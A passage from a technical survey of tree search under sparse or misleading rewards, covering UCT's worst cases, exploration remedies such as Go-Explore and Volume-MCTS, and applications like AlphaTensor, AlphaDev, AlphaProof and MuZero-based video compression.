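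*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) points out that no search can do much better than visiting the whole tree when the tree has a single hidden solution and no information distinguishes one wrong setting from another. A fair test of a search method is therefore whether it does far worse than trying everything, and whether it does better when the task has structure to exploit.

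### One misleading reward

Small rewards in the wrong place can make tree search much slower than trying everything. Orseau and colleagues analyse a tree in which one of the first two actions gives an immediate reward α, while the solution lies at depth d below the other action. On the lock, α would be a small reward for setting the first switch down when the correct setting is up.

With an even prior and c at 2, the search chooses "up" only while its exploration bonus is at least α:

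√N / (n + 1) ≥ α,

where N is the total number of simulations and n is the number that chose up. Without any guidance below that switch, n has to reach at least 2^(d−1) before the search finds the solution. The total is therefore at least (α·2^(d−1))².

For 20 switches and an α of 0.5, this is about 69 billion simulations. Breadth-first search, which visits the tree level by level and ignores rewards along the way, needs at most 2.1 million. Even with an α of 0.01, tree search needs at least 27 million.

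### The D-chain

In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a much worse case, now known as the D-chain. At each of D steps, the agent can continue or leave. If D is 20, leaving at the first step gives a reward of 0.95, leaving at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing all 20 times earns a reward of 1. To reach the best reward, the agent must therefore continue past exits whose rewards get smaller at every step.

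Coquelin and Munos analysed UCT and a variant with a larger exploration bonus. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in Coquelin and Munos's proofs and extends them to AlphaGo's selection rule.

Let m_d be the number of simulations that have continued at least d times when the search first reaches the reward of 1. The simulation that reaches it must choose to continue at every step, so continuing must have at least as high a score as leaving each time. Leaving at step d pays 1 − d/D, while no exit further along pays more than 1 − (d + 1)/D. The average for continuing is therefore lower by at least 1/D, and its exploration bonus has to make up the difference:

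c·√m_(d−1) / (m_d + 1) ≥ 1/D.

Here c is the exploration constant multiplied by the prior, which is ½ for each action. Rearranging gives

m_(d−1) ≥ (m_d / (c·D))².

Each position thus needs roughly the square of the next position's visits, divided by (cD)². If c is 2 and D is 20, the divisor is 1,600, so squaring makes little difference until the counts pass that number. Near the end of the chain, the counts at least double with each step back, because leaving has the better average and receives at least as many visits as continuing. Through doubling alone, the position reached by continuing eight times needs at least 4,096 visits, and from there back to the start, squaring raises the counts faster than doubling would.

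| Times the agent has continued | Minimum visits |
|---|---|
| 8 | 4,096 |
| 7 | about 10,500 |
| 6 | about 69,000 |
| 5 | about 3 million |
| 4 | about 5.4 billion |
| 3 | about 1.9 × 10^16 |

Orseau and Munos simplify the full calculation to a lower bound of 2^(2^k), where k is D − 1 − 2·log₂(cD), rounded down. In this example k is 8, so the search needs at least 2^256 simulations, or about 10^77. The paper prints a larger number for the same example, but its formula gives 2^256. A binary tree of this depth has only about a million leaves, so a computer could try them all in seconds.

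UCT does even worse, because its bonus grows only with the logarithm of the visits. The number of visits required at each step back is exponential in the number required at the next step, rather than its square. This doesn't contradict Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof that UCT eventually finds the best action, since the proof allows for an initial period of any length before it does.

Coquelin and Munos call UCT "over-optimistic" because its exploration bonus is large enough only if a branch's average reward soon approaches its true value. In a tree, the average can stay far below the best reward for a very long time. They also analysed a version with a much larger bonus near the root, which avoids the worst cases but explores too evenly. If every leaf on one side of the tree had a reward of 0 and every leaf on the other had a reward of 1, this version would still divide its simulations almost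 equally between the two sides for a time exponential in the depth.

### When the bound applies

The bound for AlphaGo's rule assumes that the prior is uniform, that the values are averages of rewards the search has received, and that the search can return to the same finished leaf many times. In a deterministic game, the bound would no longer hold if the program marked each finished leaf and never visited it again. Orseau and Munos therefore suggest imagining an endless tree, in which the search can keep finding new states below each exit.

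A good learned prior also avoids the problem. Suppose the policy network assigns a probability of 0.99 to continuing at every step, the exploration constant is 4, and untried actions are valued at 0. Continuing then has the higher score for roughly the first hundred visits to each position, so each simulation goes one step further along the chain than the last. The search reaches the reward of 1 after about 20 simulations.

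But the network first has to learn that prior. AlphaGo learned its first policy from human games, and AlphaGo Zero could learn from its own games because they always had a winner. An agent that starts the D-chain with an even prior mostly collects 0.95 for leaving immediately. Training on those visits would teach it to leave more often, making the reward of 1 even harder to find.

### Search traps and lookahead pathology

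Chess has a milder version of the same problem. A search trap is a move that looks reasonable but allows the opponent a short winning sequence. For the opponent, that win is a rare reward that only a few exact moves can reach.

*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) looked for "soft traps", which cost a player a significant advantage but not necessarily the game. It compared an eight-level minimax search with a two-level one in 50 grandmaster games. In 52% of the games, the two searches disagreed significantly about the value of the best move in at least one position.

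Ramanujan and colleagues also tested UCT in chess. When both sides scored positions with random rollouts and no chess knowledge, UCT took 94% of the points against a four-level minimax search. When both used a good evaluation formula from the program GNU Chess, UCT was only about as strong as a two-level minimax search, even after 50,000 simulations. So the lack of a good formula couldn't fully explain why UCT did worse in chess than in Go. One likely reason is that UCT averages the one reply that refutes a move with many harmless replies, so it is slow to lower the move's value. AlphaZero later beat the best chess programs with a similar search, which suggests that a strong policy and value network can deal with most traps.

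More search can even lead to worse decisions, an effect called lookahead pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024) demonstrated this in artificial two-player games where every position is either won or lost. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses it with a probability called the critical rate.

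For each combination of settings, UCT ran on 500 generated games of depth 50, with between 10 and 100,000 simulations. When the critical rate was 1, so that only one move was correct, UCT chose the right first move less often as it searched more. This happened with every exploration constant, branching factor and evaluation method tested. At a rate of 0.9, the effect appeared mainly in games with many moves per turn and in searches that explored more evenly. At 0.5, it almost disappeared.

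The effect occurs because both players can make mistakes on the way down the tree. Many moves later, the share of winning positions is nearly the same below a good first move as below a bad one. A small search mostly evaluates positions near the root, where the difference is still clear. As the search grows, its averages include more deep positions, which hide that difference. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this can happen even when every position is evaluated perfectly. Their proof requires a huge exploration constant, about 8,500 for a tree of 1,000 nodes, but much smaller constants produced the effect in the experiments.

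The artificial games resemble chess in their critical rate, which was above 0.9, as judged by Stockfish, in 40–50% of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled. However, they did not show that UCT gets worse with more search in chess, and they leave open whether this happens in any real task. Minimax search had the same problem in their games. The result is still a reason not to assume that a larger exploration bonus will generally fix missed rewards.

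### Go-Explore

Other remedies change what the search explores when it has no reward to follow. Go-Explore, the method in *First return, then explore*, does this by storing the states it has reached. It repeats four steps.

1. It picks a state from an archive, favouring those it has seldom visited.
2. It returns to that state, usually by restoring a saved copy of the simulator.
3. It explores from there with random actions.
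4. It adds any new kinds of state to the archive, along with the actions that led to them. If it has found a better way to reach a state already in the archive, it replaces the old one.

Returning to a previously visited state before exploring further solves two problems. An agent that explores by adding randomness to its actions may never get back to a distant state, because one random move on the way can end the episode. An agent that follows a curiosity bonus may use up the bonus near a promising area and then forget how to reach that area.

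In Atari games, Go-Explore treats two screens as the same state if they look alike when shrunk to tiny greyscale images. With this method it averaged more than 43,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for the human tester and 2,500 for the better of the two MuZero versions. When also given game-specific information, such as the current room and the keys the player held, it averaged about 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. Both Go-Explore averages come from a second phase, in which a neural network learns from the best trajectories to play a version of the game that sometimes repeats its actions at random.

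Go-Explore also solved a simulated robot task with a rare reward. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, in some cases after opening a latched door. An agent with a count-based curiosity bonus and the same information about the task never found a reward.

Go-Explore isn't strictly a form of MCTS, since it doesn't average values over a tree. It also wouldn't help with the 20 switches. Every partial setting is a new state, and none looks more promising than another, so the archive would grow to include the whole tree. Remembering states saves effort when many action sequences lead to the same place, as when a player walks around a room.

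### Epistemic MCTS

Deep Sea is a standard test of exploration. The agent starts at the top left of an N × N grid and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. The only large reward is at the bottom right, and reaching it requires the correct action at every step. Each correct step also carries a tiny penalty, so the early rewards discourage the agent from taking the correct path. A 40 × 40 grid allows about a trillion action sequences, but the agent can reach only 820 squares.

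*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) uses the search to find places where the agent lacks experience. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, rather than from randomness in the task. PUCT's bonus doesn't measure this uncertainty because the bonus depends on visit counts within the current tree. It can be large for a position the agent has actually reached a thousand times, or small for one it has encountered only during search.

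In Epistemic MCTS, every new node stores an estimate of its uncertainty as well as its value. The estimate comes from how often the agent has visited similar states, or from a network that makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones. The search then passes the uncertainty back up the tree:

variance at a node = variance of the reward + γ² · variance at the next node.

The selection rule replaces Q with Q + β·σ, where σ is the average standard deviation passed back through that action and β sets how strongly the agent explores. If two actions both have a value of 0 but their σ values are 0.05 and 0.40, the search favours the second until the agent has collected real experience there and σ falls. Ordinary PUCT would follow its prior when the values are tied. Oren and colleagues also train a separate policy for exploration, since otherwise the prior could steer the search back towards familiar actions.

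Ordinary AlphaZero failed to solve Deep Sea at any size, apart from one run on the smallest grid whose initial data happened to include a path to the goal. With Epistemic MCTS, both AlphaZero and MuZero solved grids of up to 50 × 50, and the number of steps they needed grew more slowly than exponentially with grid size. Versions that estimated uncertainty without searching needed more experience, and only two of the five MuZero runs of this type solved the 40 × 40 grid. This suggests that searching improves the uncertainty estimates themselves. AlphaZero with Epistemic MCTS also solved a 50 × 50 version with random rewards, including a misleading one in the opposite corner.

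The second test was writing programs in SUBLEQ, an assembly language with a single instruction. A program is a list of up to ten memory addresses, each with 16 possible values, which allows about a trillion programs. The agent earned a reward only for a program that passed every test case. The harder of the two tasks was to output the input unchanged. The shortest known solution has six addresses and is one of about 16.8 million possible lists of that length.

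Epistemic MCTS found correct programs for this task with far fewer attempts than AlphaZero. It did even better when it measured novelty by a program's effect on the output instead of by its full state. Many different programs have the same effect, so this version spent less of its search on variations that didn't change the output. Choosing that measure required some knowledge of what matters in programming.

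### Volume-MCTS

In continuous spaces, exact states almost never repeat, so counting visits to them is useless. Schramm and Boularias's method, Volume-MCTS, rewards the search for covering the state space evenly. It starts from the same kind of formula as the one for PUCT, but the penalty applies to uneven coverage of states instead of departures from the prior. The resulting probability of expanding node n is

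λ·Vol(n) / (α − V(n)),

where V(n) is the node's estimated value, Vol(n) is the share of the state space that belongs to it, and α is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each node's share is roughly the region closer to it than to any other node.

When all the values are 0, the formula reduces to Vol(n). Suppose nine nodes crowded around the start together cover 20% of the space, and a tenth node at the edge of the unexplored part covers the other 80%. The tenth node gets 80% of the expansions. PUCT treats an action sequence that ends back at the start as just as new as one that leads far away. As the search continues, the λ in the volume-based formula shrinks, and high-value nodes get a larger share of the expansions.

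When all values are 0, Volume-MCTS behaves like a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), a common motion-planning method in robotics. RRT picks a random point in space and extends the tree from the nearest node, so the tree grows most often from nodes next to large empty regions.

Schramm and Boularias compared Volume-MCTS with a version of AlphaZero for continuous actions. In one set of tests, a point had to cross a square maze to reach a goal, and each method could run 5,000 rollouts per episode. The table shows average rewards after training.

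| Maze size | AlphaZero | AlphaZero with a novelty bonus | Volume-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| 3 × 3 | 42 | 41 | 47 |
| 4 × 4 | 20 | 32 | 45 |
| 5 × 5 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 7 × 7 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 9 × 9 | 0 | 0 | 26 |

The results were similar for a simulated car with a limited turning circle. On a 4 × 4 maze, Volume-MCTS averaged 38 after training and both versions of AlphaZero averaged 0.

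AlphaZero's weak results may be partly due to how this version handles continuous actions. It keeps adding new actions to each node, which produces many short branches near the start. Its training was also unstable. On the 5 × 5 maze, the version with a novelty bonus scored 16 before training and 0 afterwards.

Covering the space seems to matter more than following the reward. With all rewards set to 0 during the search, untrained Volume-MCTS averaged 33.5 on the 5 × 5 maze, compared with 38 when the search used the rewards. On a simulated quadcopter task, Volume-MCTS beat the other tree searches and a standard reinforcement-learning method for sparse rewards. SST, an existing motion planner, reached the goal about as often, but its paths were longer.

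Schramm and Boularias proved that, under mild conditions, the number of expansions needed to reach a region grows at most with the square of the number of steps to it. But covering a space evenly takes many more expansions when the space has many dimensions. Dividing each dimension into ten gives 100 regions in a two-dimensional maze and 10 million for the joint angles of a seven-joint arm, and including speeds or the objects the arm handles would add more.

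### Rerooted Levin tree search

Levin tree search takes a different approach and doesn't average rewards at all. It visits nodes in order of

(depth + 1) / π(n),

where π(n) is the product of the policy's probabilities along the path to node n. The number of nodes it visits before reaching a solution is never more than the solution's own score. On the 20-switch lock, a policy that gives each correct choice a probability of 0.9 guarantees success within 173 visits. With an even policy, the guarantee is only about 22 million.

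Orseau and colleagues extended this method to use signs of progress during the search. Their version, √LTS, in effect starts a new Levin search from every node it visits and divides its effort among these searches. A function called a rerooter gives each node a weight that sets its share. A node that shows signs of progress gets a large weight, so the search below it gets more effort and isn't slowed by the low probability of the path that led there.

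Suppose the lock clicks when the first ten switches are correct, but also at nine wrong settings of those switches. √LTS can give equal weight to the starting position and to each of the ten settings that click, which guarantees that it opens the lock within 11 × 2^11, or 22,528, visits. The original Levin search, which can't restart from a click, would have to visit a large part of the tree.

Misleading rewards also slow √LTS much less. If it uses the rewards on the D-chain as weights, it needs at most (D + 1)·2^D visits, or about 22 million when D is 20. That is more than breadth-first search needs, but far fewer than 10^77. The advantage disappears if misleading rewards are everywhere, because the search then divides its effort among too many starting points. Orseau and colleagues also caution that these examples don't show √LTS is better than MCTS in general, particularly in games with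 an opponent or random events. Their guarantees apply only to deterministic tasks.

The 2024 paper is theoretical and leaves open where the weights should come from. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to obtain them automatically. The first groups the states found so far into clusters with many connections inside them and few between them, such as the rooms of a building. Each newly visited node gets a weight of 1 divided by the approximate size of its cluster. The first state found in a new room therefore gets a high weight, and later states get lower weights as the search fills the room. The second uses a learned estimate h of the distance to the goal and sets the weight of node n to exp(−α·h(n)/h(start)), where α is a positive constant.

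Tuero and colleagues also combined the two. They report that their methods needed less search to learn than earlier ones on the planning problems they tested, and that they worked on complex problems where methods that generate explicit subgoals failed. The clustering needs no reward and no human description of the task, so it could in principle find the door to a new room without anyone defining a room first.

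### Variance-driven exploration

*Variance Driven Exploration* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) considers rewards that are hard to see because they are noisy. In its example of three slot machines, the best one pays 2 with a probability of 0.3 and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.60. The other two pay almost exactly 0.59 and 0.56 every time. After 40 plays of each, the best machine may have averaged only 0.42 through bad luck. An exploration bonus of 1/√40, or about 0.16, raises this to 0.58, still below the second machine's average, so a rule that uses this bonus would stop playing the best machine.

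Their method, VarDE, samples the action a with the highest

w(a)² · σ(a)² / (N(a)·(N(a) + 1)).

Here σ(a)² is the variance of action a's results, and N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a. The weight w(a) measures how much a change in the action's estimated value would affect the final decision. It is larger for actions with higher estimates, but never 0. In the example, the best machine has by far the most variable results. With typical settings, its score is more than 200 times that of either alternative, so VarDE plays it again.

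The tree-search version applies this rule at every node and needs a model that can simulate transitions and rewards. Luong and colleagues compared it with UCT and five other methods on three small grid worlds, averaging 100 runs. In one of these worlds, FrozenLake, the agent slips at random and earns a reward only at the goal. In all three, the actions VarDE recommended had the highest estimated value throughout planning. It also had the lowest error on artificial trees of various sizes.

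These results apply to rewards that the search has already begun to find. If every simulation returns 0, all actions have the same estimated value and no variance. VarDE then uses the same minimum variance for every action, so it samples them evenly. On the 20-switch lock, it would do no better than UCT until it found the reward by chance.

### What the remedies require

All of these methods except VarDE give the search a signal to follow before it has found a reward. They differ in which signal they use and in what they need from the environment.

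| Method | Where it directs the search | What it needs | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Explore | Rarely visited states | Restorable states, or a policy that can return to them | Atari games and a simulated robot arm |
| Epistemic MCTS | States the agent has little data about | A simulator or learned model, and a measure of novelty | Deep Sea and short assembly programs |
| Volume-MCTS | Large unvisited regions | A simulator and a meaningful distance between states | Simulated mazes and a simulated quadcopter |
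| √LTS | Nodes that show signs of progress | A deterministic simulator and useful clues | Mathematical examples, then planning problems |
| VarDE | Noisy actions that could change the decision | A simulator and some observed rewards | Small grid worlds and artificial trees |

The methods that explore without reward also depend on either many action sequences leading to similar states or something other than the final reward indicating progress. Deep Sea and mazes meet the first condition because they have far fewer places to visit than possible routes. The 20-switch lock meets neither condition, so no method can avoid trying a large share of the settings.

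Most of the methods also require someone to decide which states count as similar. Better choices greatly improved Go-Explore in Montezuma's Revenge and Epistemic MCTS in SUBLEQ. Two positions in a maze are easy to compare, but it is harder to tell whether two camera images of a half-inserted plug show the same situation. Tuero and colleagues' method partly avoids this decision by clustering states according to how they connect. The search still has to detect when it has returned to a state, which is difficult with noisy sensors.

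None of these tests took place on a physical robot. Two of the methods have versions that don't need to reset the environment to a saved state. Epistemic MCTS with MuZero searches inside a learned model, but has solved only small grids. Go-Explore can train a policy to travel back to a state in its archive, and this version also worked in Montezuma's Revenge. But on a real robot, every return would be another physical attempt. Returning ten times to each of 1,000 states would take 83 hours at 30 seconds per attempt, not counting the time people spend resetting the task.

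Volume-MCTS is the closest to existing practice, because roboticists already use RRT and similar planners to find paths around obstacles. Finding these paths mainly requires knowing the shapes of the robot and its surroundings and how the robot moves. Fitting a plug also depends on friction and contact, which simulators reproduce less accurately.

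## Real tasks with an exact simulator, from 2018

AlphaZero's method has produced useful results in mathematics, software and chemistry, including on problems with far more possible moves than Go. In most of these problems, a program can carry out a whole attempt and check the result on a computer, so it can make huge numbers of attempts without acting in the physical world. Some of the rewards were still rare, but being able to make so many attempts made several remedies practical.

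### Multiplying matrices

The ordinary way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices uses eight multiplications of numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that uses seven. Applying his method at two levels to 4 × 4 matrices takes 49 (7²) multiplications instead of 64. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for such methods into a single-player game.

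The program AlphaTensor starts with a three-dimensional grid of numbers, called a tensor, that describes the matrix multiplication to perform. Each move subtracts a simpler tensor, built from three lists of numbers, and corresponds to one multiplication in the resulting algorithm. The player wins by reducing the grid to zeros. The rules are arithmetic, so the moves of a winning game always form a correct algorithm.

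For most matrix sizes of interest, there are more than 10^12 possible moves at each step, so random play is very unlikely to reduce the tensor to zero. AlphaTensor's reward therefore gives credit for getting close. Each move subtracts one point, and a game that reaches the move limit loses extra points based on how many more moves the remaining tensor could need.

AlphaTensor also trains on solved examples. Breaking a tensor into simple parts is hard, but adding parts together is easy, so the researchers added up random parts to make tensors with known solutions. Training on these and the real problem together worked much better than training on either alone. This approach helps only when the solutions have patterns in common, so it would fail on the four-digit keypad, where practising on locks with known codes doesn't help find the code of another lock.

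AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1. Strassen's method uses 49, and no one had improved on that in this setting for about 50 years. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76.

### Sorting a few numbers

AlphaDev, another program based on AlphaZero, writes short sorting routines one processor instruction at a time (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*). After each instruction, it runs the unfinished routine on test inputs and compares the outputs with the correct order. The reward combines measures of correctness and speed. For a routine that sorts three numbers, the tests can cover every possible order.

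One wrong instruction can make a routine incorrect, so few possible routines are correct. Testing after every instruction gives AlphaDev some feedback before the routine is complete.

AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, while the best human version has 18. For five numbers it has 42 instead of 46, and for four numbers it matches the human version at 28. One saving came in finding the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. An earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so the routine only had to compare A and B. The LLVM project's standard C++ library, which has several million users, adopted AlphaDev's routines for all three lengths.

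For routines that accept lists of varying length, fewer instructions did not always make them faster. When AlphaDev minimised the number of instructions, its routines were 36–45% shorter than the human ones. Mankowitz and colleagues then rewarded measured speed instead, using timings from 100 machines, and the resulting routines took 4–6% less time than the human ones.

### Searching for proofs

Rewards are much rarer in mathematical proof, because an attempt either proves the statement or doesn't. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, which checks every step of a proof written in its formal language.

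A state in AlphaProof's search consists of the facts available so far and the goals still to prove. An action is a tactic, a short text command that might apply a known theorem or simplify an equation. Lean serves as the simulator by either rejecting the tactic or returning the new state, and its core verifies any finished proof. The researchers added functions to save and restore states, so the search can resume from any state it has visited.

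A tactic can be almost any text, so nobody can list all the legal moves. At each new position, a network with 3 billion parameters writes six candidate tactics and predicts how many steps the proof still needs. AlphaProof discards any tactics that Lean rejects and merges those that lead to the same state. It generates more candidates at positions the search visits often, starting at about 2,150 visits with the published settings.

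The search uses a version of PUCT. It converts the predicted number of remaining steps into a value between 0 and 1:

Q = 0.99^(steps − 1),

where the count includes the tactic itself. A tactic that would finish the proof has a value of 1, and one that would leave ten more steps has a value of about 0.90.

Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proofs. For example, AlphaProof could show that a number is both even and a perfect square by proving each property separately. The search gives such a position the value of its hardest part and favours working on that part, much as a chess program values a position by the opponent's strongest reply.

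AlphaProof keeps growing one search tree until it finds a proof or runs out of simulations. It has no opponent and a perfect simulator, so it never commits to a tactic, whereas AlphaGo had to commit to a move before its opponent could reply.

AlphaProof discards failed attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. Its developers therefore had to make sure that training included many successes.

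AlphaProof's network was first trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean. Next, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a valid statement to prove or disprove. AlphaProof tries to disprove a statement in half its attempts, so false statements can also produce successes.

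Training favours new problems and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. Attempts at these problems are informative because their results are hard to predict, as in a game of Go against an equally strong opponent. In the settings that Hubert and colleagues published, a problem with mixed results has 1,000 times the weight of one that AlphaProof always proves. The limit on simulations per attempt starts at 250 and rises by 17% for each recent failure, up to 16,000.

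### Easier versions of a hard problem

Some problems remain unsolved even after long searches. For these, AlphaProof generates easier or related versions and trains on them, a method Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning.

1. A Gemini language model writes variants of the target problem. It might simplify or generalise the problem, or propose an intermediate result. For a statement about all whole numbers, one variant might cover only even numbers.
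2. Lean checks that each variant is a valid formal statement. Promising variants become the starting point for more, over as many as 15 rounds, which produces hundreds of thousands of variants.
3. A copy of AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove the variants and the original problem, and trains on every success.
4. The process stops when it proves the original problem.

This gives AlphaProof rewards to learn from before it can solve the target. The table shows the share of problems it solved in two sets: 258 from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO) and 189 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

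| Method | Computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

These results don't separate the effect of the variants from that of extra computation. For each tenfold increase in computation, search gained a little over four percentage points between 2 minutes and 12 hours, and training on variants gained about five between 12 hours and 500 days. Plain search might have levelled off by 500 days, but the benchmark results don't include a plain search with that much computation.

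At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after experts had translated them into Lean by hand. AlphaProof trained for two to three days on variants of each problem it solved. One was the competition's hardest problem, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

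Both problems AlphaProof failed to solve were in combinatorics. Even with 500 TPU-days per problem, it solved only 20.3% of past IMO combinatorics problems, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory. Lack of suitable practice may be part of the reason, since the translation system correctly translated only a third of a sample of combinatorics problems, compared with 81% in algebra.

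Training on variants is the most direct remedy for a rare reward in this group of systems, but it works only if the variants share useful steps with the target and each attempt is quick. A robot that needed 30 seconds per attempt would take 69 days to try each of 200,000 variants once.

AlphaProof competed in 2024, so its results don't show whether the systems that proved research-level theorems in 2026 also used tree search. A program can use a proof assistant without searching a tree. For example, in Baldur, an earlier system that Hubert and colleagues cite, a language model writes a complete proof at once.

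### Compressing video

MuZero's first practical use was in video compression. For each frame, a video encoder chooses a setting from 0 to 255 that determines how much detail to discard. A five-second clip at 30 frames per second has 150 frames, so there are about 10^361 possible combinations of settings, roughly as many as there are move sequences in Go. The aim is to get the best picture quality without exceeding a target file size, so using too many bits on a simple opening leaves too few for a complex ending.

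In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained MuZero with the actual encoding software as its environment. The reward is delayed because quality and size are known only at the end of a clip, but it isn't rare, since every attempt produces both.

The researchers turned these two measurements into a win or a loss by comparing each attempt with MuZero's past results. For every combination of video and target size, the program stores running averages of the video's quality and of how far it exceeded the target. It then applies two rules.

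- If the new video or the past average exceeds the target, the new video wins by exceeding it by less.
- If both are within the target, the new video wins by having better quality.

Suppose the target is 512 kilobits per second and past attempts have averaged 530. A new attempt at 520 wins even if the picture is worse. Once the average is below 512, a new attempt wins only if it stays within the target and improves the picture.

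Ranked Reward, the earlier method for packing boxes, worked best when all the problems were about equally hard. MuZero avoids this limitation by comparing each video only with its own past results, but it has to encode every training video several times at each target size.

MuZero planned with its learned model during training, using 200 simulations per frame. The finished system uses the setting to which its policy network assigns the highest probability, without any search, because encoding has to be fast.

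Across 3,062 test clips, MuZero reduced file size by an average of 4.72% compared with the encoder's standard method at the same quality. A version also rewarded for smaller files saved 6.28%. These figures measure quality by pixel errors. With VMAF, a measure of perceived quality, the savings were only 0.53% and 1.88%.

YouTube then used the system on part of its live traffic, where it cut the amount of data by an average of 4%, according to DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022). Google DeepMind (2023) later extended the work to deciding how to group frames and which to use as references for others.

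### Allocating memory on a chip

Some machine-learning chips have a small, fast memory and a large, slow one. The compiler, which prepares a program to run on the chip, decides what to keep in the fast memory and when. In *Optimizing Memory Mapping Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wang, Sazanovich and colleagues trained a version of MuZero to make these decisions for programs running on one of Google's TPUs.

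The program goes through up to 16,490 pieces of data in order. It can copy each one into fast memory, keep using an existing copy there, or leave it in slow memory. Limits on space and copying speed determine which choices are allowed.

The true goal is a faster program, but compiling and timing each solution could take tens of minutes. The researchers measured in advance how much time storing each piece of data in fast memory would save, then used that estimate as an immediate reward. Even random legal choices earned between about a third and 70% of MuZero's final reward on four test programs.

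A game could still fail completely if an early choice left no legal move thousands of steps later. To avoid this, MuZero kept a backup of an earlier position from which it could always finish. Because the task is restorable, MuZero could return to the backup when it reached a dead end and continue from there, losing only part of its progress.

MuZero made 33 of 60 programs faster than the standard compiler did, with a best speedup of 87%. The average gain was only 0.59%, however, because some programs became much slower, including one that took about twice as long. Using the better of MuZero's and the compiler's solutions for each program raised the average gain to 4.05%.

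Wang and colleagues traced at least some of the failures to the reward. Solutions with higher rewards ran faster in the three programs with the best results, but reward and speed were only weakly related in the three with the worst. MuZero had found good solutions to the game for these last three, but the game did not accurately represent their speed.

### Planning chemical syntheses

Of these tasks, chemistry has the least exact simulator. Chemists often plan how to make a new molecule by working backwards. They look for simpler molecules that could react to form it, then do the same for each of those until they reach chemicals they can buy. *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses* (Segler, Preuss and Waller, 2017) used MCTS to automate this.

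A program extracted the rules, about 300,000 general patterns of how atoms and bonds change, from 12.4 million published reactions. About 46,000 of them fit a typical molecule, and a policy network selects at most 50 of these for the search. A second network then predicts whether each reaction would work and removes the unlikely ones.

Segler and colleagues ruled out learning from millions of games of self-play because checking a single reaction step properly would require a laboratory experiment or a detailed quantum calculation, which usually takes even longer. They trained their networks on published reactions instead, much as the first AlphaGo learned from human games.

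A rollout earns 1 if it reduces every molecule to available chemicals, part of that if it succeeds for only some of them, and −1 if it finds no solution. The policy network made success fairly common. Sampling its suggestions at random, without a tree, solved 89.5% of 497 test molecules, but took an average of 276 seconds per molecule. Tree search solved 95.2% and took 13 seconds. A conventional search with a handmade scoring formula solved only about half. (The paper gives both 45.6% and 55.5%.)

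In a blind test, 45 chemists compared the program's routes with published routes to the same nine molecules. They chose the program's route 57% of the time, which was not a significant preference. They clearly preferred its routes to those of the conventional search, choosing them 68% of the time.

### Where a good result can still fail

The chemists judged whether the routes looked plausible, and nobody in the study made the molecules. "Solved" means only that the program found a complete route according to its own rules. If each step had a 90% chance of working in the laboratory, a six-step route would work 53% of the time (0.9^6), assuming the steps fail independently.

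The network that filters out bad reactions may not catch all of these failures. Journals seldom report failed reactions, so the researchers had to generate 100 million artificial ones for training. The network also ignores temperature, catalysts and other reaction conditions. Its high accuracy on similar artificial failures doesn't show how well it would predict real ones.

The other systems check more of the result exactly, but most still leave something out.

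| Task | What the computer can check exactly | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | Correctness and number of multiplications | Speed on a particular chip |
| Sorting a few numbers | Order of the outputs on the test inputs | Speed on other machines |
| Proofs | Every step of the formal proof | Whether the formal statement matches the original problem |
| Video compression | File size and pixel errors | How the video looks to viewers |
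| Memory allocation | Whether the data fit | Speed of the finished program |
| Chemical synthesis | Whether a route follows the extracted rules | Whether the reactions work |

The search does not always need an exact simulator. MuZero used a learned model to plan video encoding settings, and the chemistry program used rules its developers knew were imperfect. MuZero could correct its model by repeatedly encoding real videos, but the chemistry program had no comparable way to learn from its failed routes.

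None of these systems learned by repeating slow physical attempts. Chemical synthesis comes closest because its plans are for the physical world, but the search ends before the first experiment begins. Slow attempts can also be a problem in software, as in memory allocation, where the true result takes too long to measure.

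## Robots, vehicles and other physical systems, from 2018

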